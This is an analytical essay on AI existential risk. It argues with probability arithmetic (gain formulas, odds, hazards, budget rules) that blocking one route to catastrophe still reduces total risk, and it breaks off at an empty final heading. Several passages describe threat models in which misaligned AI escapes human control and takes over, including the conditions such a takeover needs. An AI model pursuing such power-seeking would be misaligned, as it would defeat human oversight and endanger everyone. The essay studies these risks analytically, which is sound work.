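# The value of blocking one route to AI catastrophe when routes are uncertain and unequal in size

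## The claim that blocking one route to AI catastrophe changes nothing

An existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is an outcome in which AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. Researchers who take this possibility seriously usually see more than one way it could happen. For example, AI systems might escape human control, or terrorists might use them to create a plague. Each of these ways is a route to catastrophe, and much safety work aims to block only one. One objection to such work is that closing one route changes nothing while the others remain open. This objection is correct under one easily missed assumption and mostly wrong without it.

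### What counts as a catastrophe, and how it might happen

Definitions of catastrophe vary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: extinction, in which no humans are left alive; irreversible collapse, in which survivors can never rebuild enough of civilization to have much of a future; and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost for good any real say over where civilization goes. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) counts a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years as a catastrophe, but not a future in which AI systems hold political control while people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

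The usual shorthand for the chance of AI catastrophe, p(doom), is also vague. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects some public estimates: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Hinton also calls such numbers gut feelings.

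Five routes come up again and again:

- Misalignment: AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, and take control from humans in order to achieve them.
- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, for instance by having it design a pandemic virus.
- War: a country attacks a rival before the rival can finish an AI that would let it dominate everyone else, and the fighting escalates.
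- Human seizure of power: whoever controls obedient and very capable AI uses it to rule everybody else for good.
- Gradual loss of human influence: competition pushes people to hand one decision after another to AI systems, each of which does what its user wants, until human wishes no longer steer society.

Most of this list comes from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which treats a human seizure of power as a kind of misuse and adds the risk that accumulating AI-driven disruptions weaken societies until they collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the concentration of power under systemic risk, a third category alongside misuse and misalignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts it directly with misalignment, arguing that people who controlled AI of that kind would hold more power than any human can plausibly be trusted with. Different works can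 therefore put the same scenario under different headings, which makes their numbers harder to compare.

### Why survival might require many things to go right

A risk model is disjunctive if any one of several conditions would cause disaster, and conjunctive if all of them must hold at once. If a disjunctive model is right, survival requires avoiding every condition. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives Nate Soares as its example of disjunctive thinking about AI. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has spent years working on making advanced AI behave as intended.

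In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares, writing as So8res, put the chance of ruin "in our lifetimes" above 90%. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) He thinks most possible outcomes are catastrophic, because survival requires many separate things to go right. He wrote the post to correct people who kept telling him that he must see catastrophe as a narrow target that humanity would somehow hit.

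Some of those things concern the state of the world. There has to be a way to use early AGI to prevent the world's destruction, and a leading developer has to know of it and accept it. That developer also needs time, which very likely means either a lead of several years or rivals who deliberately hold back, and no government may clumsily intervene and stop the attempt. Other things concern the technical work. Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they have to solve much of the problem before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one while they finish. Others concern the developer's own organization. Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under immense pressure, and its staff must not split into factions or leak the technology. On this view, a single failure at almost any of these points can be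 enough to cause catastrophe.

Soares says the factors on his list are not totally disjunctive, because a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run developer or for missing global coordination. He also grants that the factors are correlated and that humanity might avoid the problem, for example by learning to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI, though he is pessimistic about that too.

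The figure above 90% also covers only misalignment. Soares left misuse out because, if humanity cleared every hurdle on his list, he would feel fairly optimistic about the people in charge and would consider the remaining risks "much more moderate and tractable". The disjunction in the post is therefore between ways of failing on a single route. The larger claim that misalignment, misuse, war and other routes would each lead to catastrophe needs a separate argument.

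All of this dates from July 2022, and Soares has not become more hopeful since. In August 2025 he told The Times that the probability of extinction was "at least 95%" if current trends continue (*AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says*, 2025). The same month he co-authored *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods. In October 2026 he thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, though he did not think the outcome inevitable (Gioino, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, 2026). He did not withdraw the 2022 estimate in any of these statements, but they don't establish a trend, because the 95% figure assumes that the world stays on its present course and the 2026 estimate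 covers only ten years.

### The objection to working on one route

The usual case for safety work is a sum about small probabilities and enormous stakes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety, and the reasoning behind it: if they cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is roughly a thousandth of everyone alive. The objection to targeted work is that nobody who works on one route can deliver even the 0.1%. It runs as follows:

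1. Several routes lead from advanced AI to existential catastrophe.
2. Each of them would succeed on its own.
3. So if people block one route, another brings about the catastrophe anyway.
4. So blocking one route leaves the outcome unchanged.

The reasoning is familiar from everyday life. Suppose a car has a dead battery and an empty fuel tank, either of which is enough to stop it from running. If the owner replaces only the battery, the car still won't run, even though the new battery works.

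Several published arguments about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, lean toward this claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a full technical solution, built into every leading AI system, would by itself eliminate only the first of their five risks, because the other four do not depend on the AI being misaligned. *alignment is not all you need* similarly argues that even if developers solve alignment perfectly, the first to build advanced AI could dominate everyone else, and people whose labor nobody needs would have little leverage over how others treat them.

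Nielsen (2025) argues this most forcefully in *ASI existential risk*. He imagines a doomsday cultist who asks an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms humans at virtually everything, for a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. A well-aligned system would refuse, but other people can build systems without safeguards or remove the safeguards from existing ones. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic agent. Nielsen concludes that the danger lies in the power that superintelligence confers, whether or not any single system is aligned. He also suspects that much alignment work hastens the arrival of that power.

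These are good reasons to think that solving alignment would leave serious risk, but not that it would achieve nothing. Nielsen says that nobody knows of a cheap technology capable of ending humanity, only that there may be one still to be discovered. *Alignment is not all you need* calls for solutions to the other problems as well as to alignment. The numbered version of the objection makes a considerably stronger claim than either.

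### The hidden premise: certainty

The problem is that step 2 has two readings. It may mean that each route is sufficient, so that if a misaligned AI takes over for good, that is a catastrophe whatever happens elsewhere. This is true more or less by definition, and it is all that a disjunctive model requires. Or it may mean that each route is certain to end in catastrophe unless somebody blocks it. Step 3 depends on the second reading, which the first does not support. In the car example, a new battery is no help to an owner who knows that the tank is empty, but it may well get the car going if the fuel gauge often sticks at zero, since there could still be fuel in the tank.

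The objection therefore rests on an unstated premise that at least one of the remaining routes is certain to cause catastrophe. For the objection to hold no matter which route people block, at least two routes must each be certain to cause catastrophe on their own, a condition called strict overdetermination. If only one route were certain, blocking it could still prevent catastrophe. The rest of the discussion considers the objection when strict overdetermination fails.

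Hardly anyone who gives a number believes in strict overdetermination. The chance that at least one route succeeds cannot be smaller than the chance that any particular route does, so a person who puts p(doom) at 25% cannot also hold that some route is certain, or even that it is more likely than 25%. Yampolskiy's 99.99% comes close, but it is a figure for all routes together, and several routes that are merely likely could produce it between them. Soares's 2022 position is an awkward fit as well. A person who thinks one route more than 90% likely, and expects the rest to be moderate once humanity has dealt with it, has a strong reason to work on that one route. (His optimism about the rest did assume that competent people had cleared every hurdle. It might not survive a lucky technical fix in a badly governed world.)

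A more direct reply is that AI risk is not purely disjunctive. For a single AGI project to end in a takeover, the system has to pursue goals that make power useful to it, its developers have to fail to align it, it has to get hold of real-world resources, and it has to be strong enough to win. If each of these has an even chance given the ones before it, the project ends in catastrophe about one time in sixteen. The risk builds up over many projects, because each is another opportunity to fail, but a long list of possible failures does not make catastrophe certain for any single project. The EA Forum cites a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, with six conditions that must all hold, as an example of a conjunctive model, and describes both kinds of model as simplifications of a world that mixes them.

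Cappelen and colleagues apply the disjunction to survival instead of catastrophe. In their model, humanity has four layers of protection and survives if any one of them works: science never manages to build extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, its goals keep it from destroying people, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Catastrophe therefore requires all four to fail. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they expect every layer to face serious trouble, and the layers may fail together. Still, the choice between "many things must go right" and "many things must go wrong" is partly a choice of how to divide up the same events, and it settles very little until somebody assigns them probabilities.

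In a comment on Soares's post, a reader called titotal noted that the argument needs a premise Soares had not listed, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Titotal thought the probability of this quite low. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass, and gave the example of the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, which overtook some 2,500 years of human study of the game in about three days. This is a reason to think a contest would go badly for humanity, but it doesn't make defeat certain, particularly if the contest depends on factories and laboratories as well as thought.

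A long list of routes to catastrophe can make the total risk look too high. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that people find middling probabilities reasonable, so an author who lists enough ways for something to happen, and gives each a modest-looking chance, can reach a huge total without anyone objecting to a single entry. Ten independent failures at 30% each give about a 97% chance of at least one, compared with about 40% if the correct figure for each is 5%. The threshold for catastrophe can also drop as the list grows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm, which is sensible for their purposes but far below extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that showing a global disaster would be permanent takes a further argument. A war that meets the lower threshold might leave most of humanity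 alive and able to rebuild.

Estimating the value of blocking a route therefore requires each route's standalone probability, which is the chance that it would cause catastrophe if no other route existed. The condition matters because one catastrophe can prevent another. If an AI kills everyone in 2035, it prevents a world war that would have killed everyone in 2040, but the standalone probability of war still counts that case. Routes are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of another. For example, learning whether misalignment would have ended in disaster wouldn't change the chance of a disastrous war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "independent" more loosely, to mean that the risks they discuss rest on different assumptions and that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Real routes may well not be independent in the stricter sense, but it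 is easiest to start by assuming that they are.

Total risk is the probability that at least one route causes catastrophe. It is usually lower than the sum of the routes' standalone probabilities, because that sum counts a future more than once if two or more routes would each have caused catastrophe in it. The objection is right about those futures, since blocking one route leaves another that still causes catastrophe, but blocking a route does prevent catastrophe in the futures where only that route would have caused it.

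## What blocking a route gains when the other routes might not succeed

The gain from blocking a route is the resulting fall in total risk, in percentage points. If the routes are independent, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate it.

### Deriving the gain

Suppose there are n routes, with standalone probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Route 1 comes to nothing with probability 1 − p₁, route 2 with probability 1 − p₂, and likewise for the rest. Humanity escapes only if every route comes to nothing. Because the routes are independent, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances, and total risk is whatever remains:

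total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

*Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies the same rule to existential threats of every kind, multiplying the fractions of civilizations that survive each threat to get the fraction that survives them all.

Blocking route k reduces pₖ to zero. The factor (1 − pₖ) then becomes 1 and drops out of the product, so the chance of survival rises to the product over the other routes alone. Subtracting the old chance of survival from the new one gives:

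gain from blocking route k = pₖ × the product of (1 − p) over all the other routes

Blocking a route prevents a catastrophe only if that route would have caused one and no other route does. The chance that the route would have caused a catastrophe is pₖ. The residual risk is the chance that, in those cases, another route causes one anyway. The gain from the block is therefore pₖ times one minus the residual risk.

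Hardly any project could block a route completely, but the same formula covers partial blocks. Work that cuts pₖ by a fraction f gains f times as much as a full block would, so even a small cut has some value. For example, halving the chance of a misaligned takeover gains half as much as eliminating it.

The gain formula matches one from reliability engineering, with routes in place of parts and catastrophe in place of breakdown. If a machine stops whenever any one part fails, a given part determines whether the machine runs only when all the others are working. The probability that all the others are working is called Birnbaum's measure of the part's importance. Notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, multiply this measure by the part's own probability of failure. They call the result the system unavailability "caused" by that part, and suggest using it to choose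 which parts should get preventive maintenance. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, warns that Birnbaum's measure is unusable when components depend on one another, for instance when a single cause can disable several of them. The same applies to routes that share causes.

### Two routes

Here is what the formula gives for two routes, A and B, when people block A:

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Total risk | Risk after blocking A | Gain |
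|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 1 | 0.2 | 100% | 20% | 80 points |

The objection is right about the top row, which is strict overdetermination. In the second row, both routes are still so dangerous that people might well call each of them certain in everyday speech. But rounding 0.9 up to 1 leaves out a gain of nine percentage points, which is close to a one-in-ten chance of preventing the end of human civilization.

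The bottom row shows that for a block to gain anything, only the routes left open need to be uncertain. Route A is certain to succeed, but blocking it gains 80 points because route B will probably fail. Blocking B instead would gain nothing, since A would still be certain to succeed.

### Many moderately likely routes

However, uncertainty about the other routes doesn't guarantee a large gain from blocking one. If ten routes each have a 37% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total risk is about 99%, and blocking one lowers that by only about 0.6 percentage points. Blocking it prevents catastrophe only if the other nine all fail, and the chance of that is below 2%.

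*Universal Doomsday* starts from ignorance and reaches similarly bleak numbers. For each threat, it treats every survival fraction between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the average is one half. Before any further evidence, the chance of surviving N threats is therefore (1/2)^N. For ten threats this is about 0.1%, and removing one threat would raise it to only about 0.2%.

The objection still holds in a weaker form, because blocking one route achieves very little if there are enough moderately likely routes. But the number of routes depends partly on how finely an author divides them. Five independent routes at 37% each have the same combined probability as a single route at 90%. The ten-route case is therefore the second row of the table with each route split into five, and blocking five of the ten gains the same nine points. An author who lists engineered plagues, attacks on power grids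 and autonomous weapons separately will find a smaller gain per entry than one who groups them as misuse. The sensible way to count routes is by what a given piece of work would block. If better screening of DNA orders would stop only some plagues, it should be credited with stopping those plagues, not all misuse.

### Why the second block gains more than the first

With two routes at 0.9, the first block raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, a gain of 9 points, and the second raises it from 10% to 100%, a gain of 90. Both blocks multiply the chance of survival by ten, but the second gains more points because it starts from a higher chance. In general, blocking a route with probability p multiplies the chance of survival by 1/(1 − p), whatever the order. In the ten-route case, the first five blocks together gain about 9 points and the last five about 90.

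This matters to people who work on different routes at the same time. Suppose one team has an even chance of blocking route A, another team has an even chance of blocking route B, and neither team's success depends on the other's. Working alone, either team would raise the chance of survival from 1% to 5.5%. Together they raise it to about 30%. If each team worked out its gain as though the other didn't exist, the two estimates would add up to 9 points, when the real joint gain is 29. Either team's departure would cost nearly 25 of those points. (They can't both claim 25 points as their own share, because that would come to more than the total.)

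A team estimating its own gain should therefore use the probabilities the other routes will have after other people's work, not those they would have if everyone else did nothing. Otherwise the objection could become self-fulfilling, with each team giving up because the other's route was open and so leaving its own route open.

Rising returns also favor spreading effort between routes that are about equally likely. Suppose halving a route's probability takes half as much effort as eliminating it. With two routes at 0.9, putting all the effort into one raises survival to 10%, while halving both raises it to about 30%. If both routes are certain, eliminating one leaves no chance of survival, while halving both gives a 25% chance. Strict overdetermination is therefore a good reason to spread effort across routes rather than stop working on all of them.

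### What the probabilities mean

A probability of 0.9 that a route leads to catastrophe can be either a physical chance or a degree of confidence. If it is a physical chance, the outcome is still open, and nine in ten of the futures that could follow from the present end in catastrophe by that route. If it is a degree of confidence, the route is already either certain to cause catastrophe or certain not to, perhaps because of some fact about how minds form goals, and 0.9 is how sure somebody is that it will. *Universal Doomsday* distinguishes the two. The fraction of civilizations that survive a threat works like a chance, and the spread of values that the fraction might have represents ignorance.

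The formula gives the same average gain whether the probabilities describe chance or our confidence, but it averages over different things. If two routes each have a 0.9 chance of leading to catastrophe, blocking A lowers total risk by 9 percentage points. If we are instead 90% confident that each route is certain to lead to catastrophe, there is an 81% probability that both are certain, in which case blocking A achieves nothing, and a 9% probability that only A is certain, in which case blocking it saves everyone. Someone who says that blocking A won't change the outcome is then probably right, but the work may still be worth doing, just as a smoke alarm is worth having in a house that probably won't catch fire.

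The two readings also differ in what research could achieve. Suppose there is only enough money to block one of the two routes. If the probabilities are chances, research can correct a mistaken estimate, but once 0.9 is right, nobody can learn in advance whether a route will lead to catastrophe. If they are degrees of confidence, a study might establish whether route B is certain to do so before anyone spends the money. There is a 0.9 probability that B is certain, in which case the money should go to B and gains 10 points, because A has a 10% chance of being harmless. There is a 0.1 probability that B is harmless, in which case the money should go to A and gains 90 points. The average gain is 18 points, twice what the same money gains without the study.

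Real estimates presumably mix chance with uncertainty about facts. Whether a pandemic virus escapes a laboratory in a given year looks like chance, while whether current training methods produce AI systems that seek power looks more like an unknown fact. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend research that suits the second kind of question. They argue that even when nobody can estimate the probability of extinction precisely, people can ask which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which interventions would still work across the plausible conditions.

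### The logistic success curve

Some people think humanity's chances are so poor that ordinary improvements barely raise them. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, from Soares's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains this idea through an imaginary conversation. Amber has invested in a company building drones that buy and sell goods, and its boss sees no need to think about security yet. She hopes some advice could raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that improvements multiply the odds rather than add percentage points. If the odds start at 1,000,000 to 1 against, good advice might make success five times as likely, but the odds would still be 200,000 to 1 against.

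Plotting the chance of success against the number of such improvements gives a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Coral says a project with a 15% chance of success would be on the useful part of the curve, where the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise the chance to about 47%. Near the bottom of the curve, each improvement also adds more to the chance of success than the one before. Starting from a million to one, eight fivefold improvements would bring the drone project to about 28%, with almost all of that coming from the last two.

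Blocking a route multiplies the probability of survival, and when that probability is small, this is almost the same as multiplying the odds by the same factor. A world with ten routes, each with a 37% chance of leading to catastrophe, is near the bottom of the curve, and blocking one route there raises the chance of survival from 1% to 1.6%. The curve doesn't show whether the actual world is near the bottom.

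Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argues that we are not "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", where extra effort barely improves the odds. He estimates that humanity has a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the alignment field barely grows and makes no surprising discoveries. AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align, though they might also be extremely hard. If they were easy, developers could use them in large numbers to do safety research, watch other AI systems and enforce standards, so that misaligned systems would at least be rare. He says the case for hopelessness usually combines three claims: AI will very quickly outgrow its supervisors, even human-level ability tends to bring dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. He considers each claim plausible but less than 50% likely.

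Karnofsky also says he could imagine becoming about 70% confident in Soares's view after a lot more thought. This is a probability of the second kind because it measures confidence that a route is close to certain, and it still leaves a substantial chance that luck could matter. Some of his reasons for optimism have since weakened. He took comfort from the fact that developers trained the best models of the time mostly to predict text, with little training based on the outcomes of long tasks. He guessed correctly that this would change for the worse.

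Karnofsky's argument covers only misalignment, and he notes that there are other risks. By the gain formula, it therefore most strengthens the case for working on other routes. If an AI takeover isn't certain, preventing misuse or war may save a future that misaligned AI would not have destroyed. To make the same case for working on misalignment, one would need to argue that misuse, war and other routes might not lead to catastrophe either, and Karnofsky doesn't do this.

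### Thorstad's argument about background risk

Measuring the gain in percentage points of risk leaves open how much each point is worth. Many people who work on existential risk think a point is worth an astronomical amount, because the future could hold so many lives. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that this view overlooks background risk, the danger from everything a project doesn't address. If background risk is high, the people a project saves will probably soon fall victim to something else.

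Thorstad's main example is a published estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. The estimate assumes that, barring such a catastrophe, ten billion people will live on Earth at any time for the next million years. In one of its three versions, each year of life saved costs between $18 and $50. Thorstad adds other existential risks and assumes that total risk stays at 20% per century, which raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the program lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities. If total risk is only 1% per century and the program works in every century, the original figures hardly change.

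This discount differs from the one for residual risk. Thorstad assumes for simplicity that a biological and a non-biological catastrophe never fall in the same century, so their probabilities add up and overlap doesn't reduce the program's value. The program loses value only because of catastrophes in later centuries.

Thorstad generalizes the point in *High risk, low reward*. If every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is only 4v at 20% risk but nearly 1,000v at 0.1%. Halving this century's risk adds 0.5v whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. In a comment on Harris's summary of the paper, a reader calculates that the future's value rises from 4v to 4.5v in the first case and from 49v to 49.5v in the second. Cutting this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the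 starting risk is higher. A one-point cut is worth 0.01v/r, which is 0.5v if the risk is 2% but only 0.05v if it is 20%. People who stress how dangerous the world is may therefore be weakening the case that their own work is astronomically important.

Even cutting the risk in every century gains little if the cut is small. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by 10% is worth about half a century of human life, cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries, and cutting it by 99% is worth 495. Here too, most of the value comes from removing the last of the risk.

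None of this shows that blocking one route changes nothing. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may well be valuable, but he disputes that its value is astronomical. For people alive today, it makes little difference whether civilization lasts another four centuries or another million. The eight million lives in the calculation Gowers described are those of people already living, so danger in the twenty-third century would not reduce the benefit to them.

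The best reply to the argument itself is that risk need not stay high. In Thorstad's example, a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of one weekend, and will probably live a long life if they survive, has every reason to try to survive. A person who faces the same daily chance for a whole year is almost sure to die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time. The time of perils hypothesis is the view that humanity's situation is like the weekend. On Thorstad's figures, if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century.

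Carl Shulman gives reasons to expect the period of high risk to be short. Cheap detection and sterilization could make civilization immune to biological threats, settlements in space would limit the damage from any local disaster, and aligned AI could block misaligned AI and enforce treaties more or less indefinitely. He puts the chance of reaching such a stable state above 50%. Shulman also borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's point that when the long-run rate of risk is unknown, the lowest plausible rate has the most influence on the average outcome. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive for the average of 4 and 999 more centuries, or about 500. Averaging the two rates first gives a risk of about 10% and only around nine more centuries, but this wrongly treats a fixed, unknown rate as if it were redrawn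 each century. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar reply to Thorstad, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that great confidence either way about humanity surviving a billion years would be unwarranted.

Thorstad still doubts that the hypothesis deserves a probability anywhere near 1%. His post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on the blog Reflective Altruism, points out that the hypothesis combines several strong claims: risk is very high now, it will soon fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low for a million years or more. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who had argued that even 1% would make the expected stakes enormous, answers in the comments that Thorstad can't treat his own starting assumptions as the default that others must argue him out of.

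Thorstad is right that the time of perils hypothesis needs evidence, and a round number like 1% isn't evidence. But *High risk, low reward* examines three arguments for the hypothesis and mentions only in a footnote the one that matters most here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Readers of Harris's summary complained about this, since that argument is why many people who worry about AI believe in a time of perils at all. One of them also asked whether the danger from AI ends once researchers have worked out alignment or returns every century for as long as AI systems are smarter than people. If it ends, blocking misalignment removes that danger for good. Otherwise, each generation has to block the route again, and Thorstad's arithmetic still largely applies.

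## Why work on the largest route gains more than its probability suggests

Routes to catastrophe are unlikely to be equally probable, and when they differ, the choice of which to block matters a great deal. Suppose misalignment has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe, misuse has a 10% chance, and the two are independent. Total risk is then 91%. Blocking misalignment cuts it to 10%, a gain of 81 percentage points, while blocking misuse cuts it only to 90%, a gain of 1 point. Blocking misalignment therefore gains 81 times as much as blocking misuse, even though misalignment is only nine times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

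The extra factor of nine comes from the route that stays open. Blocking misalignment prevents catastrophe if misalignment would have caused one and misuse wouldn't, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9. Blocking misuse prevents catastrophe in the reverse case, which has a probability of only 0.1 × 0.1. The larger route is more likely to cause catastrophe, and once it is blocked, the smaller route is less likely to cause one anyway.

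### The ratio of gains is the ratio of odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A route with a 90% chance has odds of 9, and one with a 10% chance has odds of 1/9.

The gain from blocking route k is pₖ times the chance that all the other routes come to nothing. Let S be humanity's chance of survival before anybody blocks anything, which is the product of (1 − p) over every route. Dividing S by (1 − pₖ) takes route k out of that product, so:

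gain from blocking route k = pₖ × S / (1 − pₖ) = S × the odds of route k

S is the same number whichever route people choose to block. In a comparison of two routes it cancels, and the ratio of their gains is the ratio of their odds. In the example, 9 divided by 1/9 is 81. (If some route is certain, S is zero and its odds are infinite, so the earlier form of the formula has to do the work.)

Other independent routes reduce both gains by the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. If war also had a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, blocking misalignment would gain 40.5 percentage points and blocking misuse would gain 0.5.

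How far the odds depart from the probabilities depends on how large the routes are. In each row below, one route is exactly twice as likely as the other:

| Larger route | Smaller route | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2.02 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.25 |
| 50% | 25% | 3 |
| 90% | 45% | 11 |
| 98% | 49% | 51 |

The same ratios hold for partial blocks that remove equal fractions of two routes. This settles a question that Howes (2020) left open in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*. He starts from a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, in which a disaster causes extinction only if it begins, then spreads, then kills the survivors. Halving the chance of any one stage halves the chance of extinction from that disaster. Howes wonders whether all such halvings are equally valuable. He writes out the total risk from several disasters, each with its own stages, but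 doubts that working out the effect of halving one stage would be useful.

Halving the probability of any stage within a route gains the same amount. Between routes, the gain is proportional to the route's odds, so halving any stage of the 90% route gains 40.5 percentage points, while halving any stage of the 10% route gains half a point.

### A scale on which routes add up

Risks from independent routes can be added if each is measured as −ln(1 − p), the negative natural logarithm of the chance of surviving that route. This works because chances of survival multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Probabilities and odds don't add in this way. In the example, the two probabilities sum to 100%, but the total risk is 91%. *Universal Doomsday* also uses −ln(1 − p) to combine the existential threats it considers.

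The negative natural logarithm of the chance of surviving a route is 2.303 for the 90% route and 0.105 for the 10% route. The sum is 2.408, which is also the negative logarithm of the overall 9% chance of survival.

Medical statisticians call this quantity the cumulative hazard, and *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) lists the ratio of two such hazards, along with the odds ratio, as a way of comparing risks. The cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is the average number of catastrophes that would arrive by a route over the period if they arrived at random and at a steady rate. On this scale the 90% route is about 22 times the size of the 10% route, compared with 9 times by probability and 81 times by odds. The odds measure the gain from blocking a route, while the hazard is the route's share of the total danger.

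The hazard scale makes it possible to hold total risk fixed and change only how it is spread. Take a total risk of 90%, which is a total hazard of 2.303:

- If five equal routes supply it, each has a probability of about 37%, and blocking one lowers total risk to about 84%, a gain of 6 points.
- If one route supplies 80% of the hazard, that route has a probability of about 84%. Blocking it lowers total risk to about 37%, a gain of 53 points.

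Someone who knows only that total risk is 90% can't tell whether blocking one route would reduce it by a little or a lot. The concentrated profile makes work on its largest route more valuable and work on any other route less valuable. If four equal routes supply the remaining 20% of the hazard, each has a probability of about 11%, and blocking any one of them reduces total risk by only about 1 percentage point.

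These two profiles may describe the same world, because the large route is equivalent to four of the five equal routes combined. If the large route is misalignment, and it consists of four equally likely technical failures that each need their own solution, solving one gains only 6 points.

Howes wanted a scale of this kind, on which each step down would deserve the same spending as the one before. He considered log-odds, which Cotton-Barratt had mentioned as a way to stretch out probabilities near 0 and 1, but said he had no good case for using them. The hazard scale partly meets his aim. Taking 0.1 off any route's hazard raises the chance of survival by about a tenth of its current level, so equal steps on different routes are worth the same. But each successive step is worth more than the last, because it multiplies a chance of survival that the previous step has already raised.

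### How to divide a budget

People with money to spend can rarely buy a complete block, and they may want to divide the money among several routes. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out the best division for a simple case. A decision-maker has a fixed budget and faces several independent risks. Humanity has a baseline chance s of surviving each one, and spending an amount v on that risk adds a × v to the chance. The number a, which they call addressability, measures how well the risk responds to money. The aim is to make this product as large as possible:

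chance of survival = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

In their illustration, humanity would survive one catastrophe with a probability of 4% and another with a probability of 40%. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project raises the overall chance of survival from 1.6% to 3.6%, while the second raises it only to 3.2%, even though the second adds 40 percentage points and the first adds 5. A project's benefit depends on the factor by which it multiplies a chance of survival, which is 2.25 for the first project and 2 for the second.

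Elga and colleagues prove that money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of s to a. They call this ratio the risk's complacency, and it equals the amount of money that would double the chance of surviving that risk if returns stayed constant. Each dollar spent on a risk raises its complacency by one dollar. The best plan is therefore to spend on the risk with the lowest complacency until it matches the next lowest, and then to raise both together.

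Suppose three routes have probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%. The chances of surviving them are then 20%, 50% and 80%, and the chance of surviving all three is the product, 8%. A budget of $100 million, spent entirely on one route, would add 40 points to the first chance, 40 to the second or 15 to the third. At those rates, doubling the chance of survival would cost $50 million for the first route, $125 million for the second and $533 million for the third. The first $75 million should therefore go to the first route, after which doubling its chance of survival would also cost $125 million. The last $25 million should be split evenly between the first and second routes, with nothing going to the third.

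This plan raises overall survival from 8% to 24.2%. Dividing the money equally among the three routes would raise it to only 17.9%. Spending everything on the largest route would raise it to 24%, almost as high as the best plan, so in this case a funder who can't calculate the best split should fund only the largest route rather than divide the money equally.

The rule agrees with the odds result. Suppose $1 billion would eliminate either the 90% route or the 10% route, with risk falling in proportion to spending. Raising the chance of surviving the 90% route by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, costs about $11 million. The same proportional increase for the 10% route, from 90% to 99%, costs $900 million, or 81 times as much. The rule also fits the case for dividing effort between two 90% routes, since doubling the chance of surviving either one initially costs the same.

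### How people divide it

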